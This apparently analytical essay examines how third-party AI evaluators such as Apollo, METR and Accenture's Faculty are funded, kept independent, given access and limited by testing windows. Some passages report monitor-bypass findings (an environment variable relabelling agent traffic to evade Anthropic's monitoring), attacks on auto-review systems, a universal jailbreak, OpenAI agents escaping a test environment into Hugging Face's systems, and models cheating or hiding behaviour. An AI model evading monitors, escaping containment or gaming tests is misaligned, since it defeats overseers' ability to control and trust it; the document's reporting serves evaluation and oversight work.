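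Some firms barely present their commercial work as a public check. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, signed an agreement with OpenAI alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it finds. To thezvi, this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives. Still, an evaluator with shareholders might one day hope to sell itself to a developer it tests, and the fee for an evaluation would hardly matter compared with $5 billion.

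Some researchers would not call any of these companies third parties. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses "second-party" for evaluators under contract to a developer and keeps "third-party" for outside researchers. By that standard, METR would presumably also be a second party whenever it signs a contract, even if it charges no fee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised all four of OpenAI's new assessors, including METR, because OpenAI has the final say over much of what they investigate. This slightly strengthens the case for charging, because if the developer's control is the main threat to independence, an evaluator that forgoes its fee gives up a lot of money to solve a smaller problem.

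### Apollo's second business

Apollo Research's conversion to a public benefit corporation raised the question of who would own research that donors had paid for. Apollo says it hired a valuation firm and bought the intellectual property from the old nonprofit at the assessed price, so investors did not get it for free. It also says it had told its philanthropic funders that a conversion might happen, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

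Apollo's first mission director has one of the three seats on its board and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. A second mission director will join if the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case, so the other directors could outvote them unless their mandate includes a veto. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

In a short passage on "research independence" in its announcement, Apollo promises to keep expanding its research, build the product business as a separate arm, and keep using some philanthropic money for research and governance work. The passage is reassuring about whether Apollo will continue to do research, but it doesn't explain how Apollo would stop an important customer from influencing an evaluation. The separation is also limited, since the product arm exists to turn the research into products.

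Apollo Research's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents. Apollo launched it in February 2026 with the networking company Tailscale and now says it monitors trillions of tokens a month for customers. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a version that blocks dangerous actions as they happen. By Apollo's own figures, it catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Apollo offers a free version and one for large companies.

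Suppose OpenAI bought Watcher for all of its engineers. The contract could easily be worth more than Apollo's evaluation fees, and Apollo might lose it after a harsh report. Apollo's second rule would not forbid the sale, because a purchase is neither a grant nor an investment. A group of evaluators proposed a stricter rule in an open letter, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Apollo could address most of this concern by publishing how much of its income comes from each developer it tests, and how much of that is for Watcher.

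Selling Watcher could also bias Apollo towards overstating risks. In *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), Apollo promoted Watcher by warning that coding agents lie to their users, delete data and introduce security vulnerabilities. The more people believe this, the more they will want a tool that watches their agents. A fee from a developer creates the opposite pressure, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

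The overlap is closest when Apollo tests developers' own monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists a pilot, published in July 2026, in which Apollo attacked Anthropic's auto mode, a system that allows or blocks an agent's next action. In September Apollo did the same with OpenAI's Codex auto-review, and it is now helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities it found. Apollo was a sensible choice for this work because people who build monitors probably know better than most how monitors fail. But auto mode does much the same job as Watcher Live, and Apollo stands to gain if customers conclude that developers' built-in systems are not good enough.

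Apollo Research has since said it is moving from tests of this kind to embedded evaluations, which will give it greater access to the same systems. Its team at OpenAI will have access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. A barrier between the evaluators and the people who build Watcher would matter at least as much for that engagement as any rule about the fee.

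## The case for accepting payment only under fixed conditions

Apollo Research wrote its own rules on payment and can change them at any time. Other evaluators would prefer published conditions that apply to everyone. Under these conditions, a developer could pay an outside evaluator as long as the developer doesn't own the evaluator, buy much else from it, tie its fee to the result or control what it writes.

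The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, has published two sets of conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum released AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their reports. On September 18, 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, about outside evaluators who work inside a developer. More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators, all in a personal capacity.

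The signatories object to "other significant commercial business" between developers and evaluators but don't ask developers to stop paying for evaluations, which suggests that they accept paid evaluation.

The conditions could remove much of the financial pressure on an evaluator. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year for one test, adds a $250,000 bonus for a clean report, and buys $5 million of the evaluator's software. If the evaluator writes a harsh report, it risks the bonus, the software sales and next year's test, or $5.75 million in all. Without the bonus and the software sales, the evaluator still gets a normal fee but risks only next year's $500,000, about 91% less.

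### Ownership and other business

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes an AEF-1 clause requiring that the developer not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The letter's signatories similarly want no frontier developer to own or govern an embedded evaluator. Rules about fees would not stop a developer with that kind of control from replacing the evaluator's director after a bad report.

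Outsiders can usually find out who owns a company, but financial control is harder to identify. A developer that supplied 80% of an evaluator's income would have a great deal of power over it without owning any shares.

Bak-Coleman objects that the clause covers only the developer under test. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI could test Anthropic without violating the clause, although it would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls the company, and it may have sold its stake. But if it still holds the shares, OpenAI's closest competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors.

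The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule. They treat a panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. A panelist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The Forum could adopt this rule without much trouble, though it might disqualify many people in a field with half a dozen big developers.

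The condition on other business is stricter than Apollo's rules, which forbid grants and investments from developers but not sales to them. It is also the hardest condition to keep. Large consultancies have the staff to evaluate many models at once, but they tend to be the firms that already sell services to developers or build products on their models. If developers excluded all these firms, they would have to rely on a handful of small specialists.

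A lot depends on the word "significant", which the signatories don't define. A day of staff training probably isn't significant, while a contract worth ten times the evaluation fee obviously is. A numerical limit, such as 5% of the evaluator's annual revenue, would be easier for outsiders to apply, but it would be too high for very large firms, since 5% of $50 billion in revenue is $2.5 billion.

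### Fees, editing and disclosure

The signatories want evaluators to refuse "any form of payment or other reward" that depends on their findings. This is broader than Apollo's rule against contingent payment, since "other reward" could cover a job offer or a promise of further work. An evaluator can easily refuse an explicit promise, but even without one it can still hope that a favorable report will lead to another contract.

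The letter addresses that hope separately. The signatories want protection from retaliation for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, including "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded". A developer could provide some of this protection while still paying the evaluator. If it signed a three-year contract for $500,000 a year that it could not cancel over a finding, the evaluator would still receive the remaining $1 million after a harsh report in the first year. But this would only delay the problem, because the evaluator would start to worry again as the renewal date approached.

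Guaranteed funding also doesn't help an evaluator whose contacts inside the developer are afraid to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed the public account that one of them gave. The signatories ask for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but their condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators.

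The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. A developer could redact text only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. METR took no fee for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had a right to approve its report, a term that a paid evaluator under the Forum's conditions would have to reject.

The remaining condition is disclosure. AEF-1 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist includes narrower questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

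Bak-Coleman's best criticism is about that word. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. Academic journals usually look back further. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

Two of his cases involve METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. In a later assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

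The answer was accurate. Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered the information even though the employment question didn't call for it. This suggests that METR was fairly honest and that the question was badly written, since a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

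Bak-Coleman also invents a case that combines several gaps. A brother gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

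The general duty to disclose conflicts surely would, if the brother took it seriously. But a checklist is most useful for people who don't volunteer information, and the Forum could fix much of this one by also asking about jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years and the coming year, and about shares held by close relatives.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure an evaluator. Both points apply at least as much to METR, which depends on donors and on developers' consent, as to an evaluator that charges a fee.

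### Who checks that an evaluator complies

The Forum's conditions currently rely mainly on self-reporting. Each evaluator fills in its own checklist, and readers have little to check the answers against because the contract is usually confidential.

Researchers who have tried to apply the standard from outside have run into this problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on AEF-1 to examine twelve evaluation projects, but acknowledges that the contract terms are undisclosed. Its judgments about access and independence, which three coders reached by consensus, therefore rest on what outsiders can observe. Outsiders can see who owns an evaluator and perhaps who funds it, but not whether part of its fee depends on a clean result. Some of the projects also fit AEF-1 imperfectly, because the standard is meant for outside tests of developers' systems.

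Some of the people AEF-1 is supposed to restrain also helped to write it: Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, according to the reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The letter's examples of early adoption come from the same three organisations. METR doesn't charge developers, so its use of AEF-1 is little evidence of whether the standard can restrain an evaluator that does.

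Bak-Coleman (2026) traced other ties among the Forum's members and to the industry in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. People who have run evaluations know where the pressure comes from, but it would still be better for someone else to decide whether evaluators have met the conditions. The signatories seem to agree, since they want conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced".

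### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

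Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* described the sums as commitments, but the companies could abandon an expectation more easily than a commitment. Anthropic's investment is for capacity in general and is not a fee, so it doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from testing Claude.

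Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It also says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, a position it set out in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until such sources exist, it plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and others, who would use their own money.

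The agreement appears to meet the Forum's ownership condition. Accenture is a large public company, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic owns or governs it. Direct payment also meets the letter's conditions, because the signatories object to contingent payment and other business, not to fees themselves.

It clearly fails the condition on other business. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice within Accenture built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Dario Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned a joint product for corporate technology chiefs and a jointly funded centre for designing new offerings.

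Accenture is therefore a major customer of Anthropic and also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, which is significant business by any reasonable definition. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for banks, it would damage a product that its parent company sells to banks. Stanciuc (2026) drew attention to this relationship in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* the day after the announcement.

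Accenture has some reasons to be strict. It earns tens of billions of dollars a year from many clients, so it could survive the loss of Anthropic's fees far more easily than a firm with 25 employees. Its clients will also blame it if Claude deletes their data or leaks their secrets. But Accenture could satisfy those clients by reporting a flaw to Anthropic privately and waiting for a fix. The public needs an evaluator willing to publish the flaw, and a company with a large business built on Claude has less reason to do that.

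Accenture is itself spending a billion on evaluation capacity, which makes this worse. It presumably hopes to sell evaluations to other developers too, and Anthropic has said that Accenture will work with some of them. Those developers will notice how it treats its first customer. One of them could be OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. Because Accenture sells both companies' models, it has less reason to favour either, but more reason to reassure its clients that frontier models in general are safe.

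The terms that would show whether the arrangement meets the conditions on contingent payment and editorial control are undisclosed. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that many details were still being worked out and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should report. Its later tiers for publication partly address this. It is also unclear whether Accenture would keep its funding after a damaging report. A five-year plan is more reassuring than a contract for a single test, but only if Anthropic can't end it early.

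Anthropic has partly met the disclosure condition. It disclosed that it was paying, and its business with Accenture had been public for nine months. But the signatories also want transparency about "the broader terms of the evaluation", which ought to include the fee, and Anthropic has not published that.

The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, and Anthropic's plans look good on this point. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with more than one evaluator at once. If METR's staff see the same systems as Faculty's and can disagree publicly, Accenture will find it harder to be lenient.

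Anthropic could improve the agreement without waiting for a new source of money. It could publish the fee and guarantee it for a fixed period. It could also have Accenture separate Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude and ensure that the evaluators' bonuses don't depend on those sales. Accenture would still fail the condition on other business, because it owns Faculty and profits from Claude.

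### What laws and pledges require

If evaluators can't enforce their own conditions, governments might enforce them instead. Current laws and pledges mostly require or encourage developers to bring in an outside evaluator, but the developer still does the hiring.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit but lets the developer hire the auditor, and a company that hires an auditor normally also pays it. California's AB 1405 deals with the enrollment of AI auditors. Developers could use a public register to see which auditors exist, but they would still be free to choose any of them.

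Some lawmakers want to license private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state sets safety outcomes and private "independent verification organizations" compete to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations of this kind, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state can approve up to five. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court without fully shielding it from liability. Developers would typically choose and pay the certifier under both schemes.

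In Europe, developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Developers that sign the Code appoint their own outside evaluators when it calls for them. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

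The White House accord of September 2026 includes a voluntary pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and CNBC found that nobody had yet settled how to fund the evaluators.

In the table, a dash marks a point that remains unresolved.

| Rule | Status | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| California AB 1405 | State bill on enrolling auditors | — | — |
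| Connecticut pilot | State law | Typically the developer, from a state-approved list | Typically the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Typically the developer, from licensed organisations | Typically the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act | The developer | — |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Presumably the developer | Not settled |

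Licensing could help even if the developer pays. A state that can withdraw a licence can ruin a dishonest certifier, so the certifier has more to fear than losing a client. The certifier's reports to federal overseers under the FRONTIER Act would also be harder for a developer to suppress. How much this helps depends on whether the regulator can recognise a lenient audit, but the proposals exist partly because governments understand frontier models less well than developers do.

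### Should developers choose their evaluators at all?

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also carries, opposes letting developers select and pay their own certifiers, because a certifier whose client is a developer has a financial incentive that may conflict with high standards. Supporters of private certification, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, expect certifiers to follow the technology more closely than a government agency could, and competition to keep their standards up to date. But competition can make the conflict of interest worse, because certifiers compete for developers' business and a developer may prefer the one that requires the least.

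The choice of certifier matters more when a certificate has legal value. Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, backed a California bill, SB 813, that offered developers protection from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. A developer that expects expensive lawsuits would have good reason to look for a lenient certifier.

This objection is more serious than a complaint about fees because it applies even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators, who differ only in their methods and how cautious they are, have a 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% chance of calling the same borderline model unsafe. If one of them were assigned at random, the chance of an unfavourable report would be 50%. If the developer knows their habits and hires the most lenient, it falls to 20%. The result would be the same even if every evaluator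 followed the Forum's conditions on ownership, contingent payment and editing.

The letter's call for several evaluators would help. If the developer had to hire three of the five and again chose the most lenient, the chance that at least one of the three would object is 76%, assuming they reach their conclusions independently. But an objection is useful only if the public hears about it, so each evaluator must be free to publish. The protection is also weaker if the evaluators share blind spots, and many of them know one another and use similar methods.

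A stronger remedy is to have someone other than the developer assign the evaluator, as researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. For funding, AI Frontiers favours mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers could lose their own money if they misjudged a developer's risk. Tech Policy Press favours the common fund described earlier, which developers would pay into.

The usual reply is that no one else is ready to pay for evaluations. Anthropic made this point when it announced the Accenture agreement, and the point is largely right. There is no pooled fund, government institutes can't test everything, and few evaluators can raise money as METR does. If developers stopped paying now, some evaluations would not happen. Even a somewhat lenient evaluator may find a dangerous flaw that the developer missed, and a developer that wants to fix its models will want to know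 about it.

The expense of evaluations is a much better reason for developers to pay for them than for developers to choose the evaluators, because picking a name from a list is inexpensive. A developer could keep paying while a government institute, or a panel with no business in the industry, chose from a list of qualified evaluators that had passed security checks. The main difficulty would be confidentiality, since a developer will want to veto anyone it doesn't trust with its secrets. It could be allowed a few vetoes if it had to publish how many it used.

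The lack of another payer also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Accenture, since it could have paid a firm that doesn't sell Claude. The best defence of the agreement is probably that such a firm might have been too small for the work Anthropic had in mind. That is a reason to start with Accenture and give smaller evaluators more of the work as they become able to do it.

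## Who sets the scope, the access and the deadline

No matter who pays for an evaluation, someone has to decide which question the evaluator will try to answer, what method they will use, what access they will get to the model and the developer's information, and how much time they will have. These decisions can matter as much as a conflict of interest, because even an unbiased evaluator can miss a dangerous flaw if they have only three days to work.

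Usually, the evaluator chooses the method, the developer decides what access and how much time the evaluator gets, and both have a say in the question being studied. This division is fairly similar across paid, unpaid and government-run evaluations.

### The question and the method

The developer has the first say over what is tested because it decides whom to invite. It will get tests for scheming if it invites Apollo and tests of biology if it invites SecureBio. It can also exclude a subject by inviting nobody who studies it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful.

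An evaluator has more freedom to choose what to examine within its subject. METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thinks the risk of catastrophe from current models is limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment. METR took no fee, but paid evaluators seem to have similar freedom in OpenAI's independent evaluations.

Evaluators have much less freedom when a developer wants them to confirm its own results. To replicate a test, they may have to run it again with identical prompts and scoring. In a methodology review, such as METR's for gpt-oss, evaluators can only suggest changes to the developer's method. Evaluators' control over the method therefore seems to depend more on the type of engagement than on the fee.

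Government testers also work partly with material from developers. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many requests it should refuse. They devised one that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had chosen and given them.

OpenAI has also become more involved in how evaluators measure capabilities. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex and advises them on getting the best performance from its models. This matters because a model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. A poor harness or a small token budget can make a capable model look harmless. In UK AISI's tests on simulated computer networks,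 raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

This guidance gives OpenAI some influence over the method, but it will mostly raise the measured level of dangerous capabilities, and a developer hoping for a clean report would want that level to be lower. Evaluators can also use their own setup alongside OpenAI's. METR received the Codex guide for GPT-5.6 Sol and still reported how often the model cheated when run on METR's own harness.

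Money limits the choice of method more directly. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 for each one. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test. An evaluator that couldn't raise this from fees or donations would have to use an easier test.

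### Who decides what the evaluator can see

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release. It provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only model or non-public information, when it thinks an evaluation needs it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators working inside a developer get any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

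The choice between these defaults matters because evaluators can't ask for access to something they don't know exists. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. The employee found that changing one environment variable, a setting on the computer where an agent runs, relabelled the agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. METR noted that some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If METR had needed to justify each piece of access in advance, it might never have asked for the access it needed to find them.

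METR charged nothing for that work or for reviewing what Anthropic had written about the risks from automated research in its February 2026 risk report. A developer will evidently share a good deal with an evaluator it isn't paying. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among the material Anthropic provided.

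But a developer may also withhold much of the access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis used about $400,000 of free API credits.

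Governments have had unusually good access to safeguards. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and US CAISI several versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous content, along with details such as how the safeguards worked and which vulnerabilities the developers knew of.

The same paper found that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, which would let the evaluator inspect the model's internal computations and retrain it as the evaluator chose. As of January 2026, then, neither a fee nor a government's authority had been enough to obtain this access. It can expose hidden abilities that an evaluator would miss by asking questions and reading answers, but it also creates the greatest risk of leaking the developer's secrets.

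### Four outside evaluations of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after METR, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and others had tested it. METR measured the model's time horizon, and SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology.

OpenAI gave these outside teams early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during development). It says that the teams testing hacking and biology used versions with and without safety mitigations, and that several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI later said that METR and Apollo had used this access since GPT-5.

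In the table, a dash marks a point that remains unresolved.

| Evaluator | Payment for this work | Time with the model | Version | Chain of thought | Limits it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No fee | Three weeks of work | Early checkpoints | Yes | Relied partly on OpenAI's assertions |
| Apollo Research | — (generally charges) | — | Early checkpoint | Yes | — |
| Irregular | — (has revenue from OpenAI) | — | With and without mitigations | — | — |
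| SecureBio | — | — | With and without mitigations | — | — |

METR used its access to GPT-5's chain of thought extensively. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it said that its assessments of both models relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about matters such as how it had trained them.

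A comparison of four evaluators is too small to show whether payment affects access. Only METR's payment status is clear, and the evaluators studied different subjects. Even if METR did get more time than the other three, there was a one-in-four chance of that happening if OpenAI assigned access times at random.

An evaluator can read GPT-5's chain of thought without charging OpenAI. According to OpenAI, access also depended on what was being tested. This is a sensible way to allocate access, and it would produce the differences in the table even if OpenAI ignored payment.

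A larger comparison would be hard to make from published reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations and found that only seven specified the auditors' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time.

### How long testers get

The developer usually sets the deadline by setting the release date. The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. AEF-1 describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no frontier developer appears to have given outside evaluators more time than that.

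Many have given far less time. The table shows some of the testing windows that miclchen collected from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did much of the research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected, so some entries could be wrong. The full list also leaves out evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time |
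|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
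| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR wrote that it evaluated o3 and o4-mini over "only three weeks", while OpenAI's system card listed 15 days. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

GPT-5 seems to have had the longest documented testing window of the recent models. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 20 business days before the release on August 7, but it shared its preliminary results on August 1, after only about 16 business days. Even this window met the Code's figure only if METR could keep working until the release, which is unclear.

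METR charged nothing for any of its evaluations in the table, so payment can't explain why the time it had ranged from six days to three weeks. Apollo, which generally charges, and UK AISI, which is publicly funded, had similarly little time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given "fairly short notice" and needed a "very rapid turnaround".

These figures are mixed, although people often describe testing windows as shrinking. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks in summer 2025, then fell to two weeks. UK AISI's time with new versions of Claude Opus fell from eight days to three working days in under three months. Later windows look short compared with the roughly seven months between when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 and the model's release, but OpenAI didn't say how long those experts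 could use the model.

In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and find obvious vulnerabilities. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that failed. Extra documents are also less useful because nobody has time to read them. Better access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word may need fewer runs to get a precise result. But more documents or more time would not make up for a lack of white-box access when the problem is a hidden backdoor.

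Rare behaviour is especially hard to find in a short testing window. Suppose a model sabotages its work in 1% of runs, and the evaluator can manage 40 runs a day. The evaluator has a 70% chance of seeing the behaviour in three working days, 87% in five, and almost 100% in 20. If the developer halves the number of runs allowed per day, the three-day chance falls to about 45%.

Axios reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage cap. Some testers said they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. UK AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with that account, but it is hard to say how widespread the change was because Axios did not publish dates for particular engagements.

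The Code's figure can obscure a drawback of longer windows. If an evaluator needs 20 business days with the final version, the developer has to hold back a finished model for four weeks while competitors release theirs. If the evaluator starts earlier, the model may change before release. A reasonable compromise might be to give the evaluator a month with an early checkpoint, then several days with the final version to check that the main results still hold. The developer would also have to tell the evaluator what had changed between the two.

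METR's June 2026 account of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the versions it tested but not the number of days it had. METR attributes the failed measurement to cheating rather than a lack of time. More time might have let METR repair the tasks and run them again, though the model could have found other ways to cheat. METR's *Updates* also lists a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR summarised on September 22, 2026. It is unclear how long METR had for that evaluation, so it doesn't show whether testing periods have become longer since GPT-5.6 Sol.

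Even a longer test before release would leave some questions unanswered. METR worried that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, and thought a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not check for this because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

Embedded evaluators could start earlier and would depend less on the release date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, much as US nuclear regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant. METR, an unpaid evaluator, has been able to get substantial access through embedding too, with as many people inside Anthropic as Apollo is sending to OpenAI.

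### Whether a fee buys time

Payment could help outside testers get better terms. A paid evaluator can negotiate a contract that guarantees 20 business days and access to the final version of the model and its chain of thought, while a volunteer is asking for a favour and has to accept what the developer offers. A developer that has spent $500,000 on an evaluation may also take more care not to ruin the work with its own delays.

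An unpaid evaluator can have a contract too, and METR already signs confidentiality agreements. In English and American law, a promise generally has to be part of an exchange to be enforceable, but the exchange doesn't have to involve money. The evaluator's promise to do the work and keep the developer's secrets could be enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, with a procedure for requesting more access if something unexpected turns up. An evaluator could ask for those terms whether or not it charged a fee.

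It is also unclear whether paid evaluators get such guarantees. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published cover confidentiality and publication, not testing time. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, for a release on February 5. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. If Anthropic was paying Apollo, then a paid evaluator did not get enough time to reach a conclusion.

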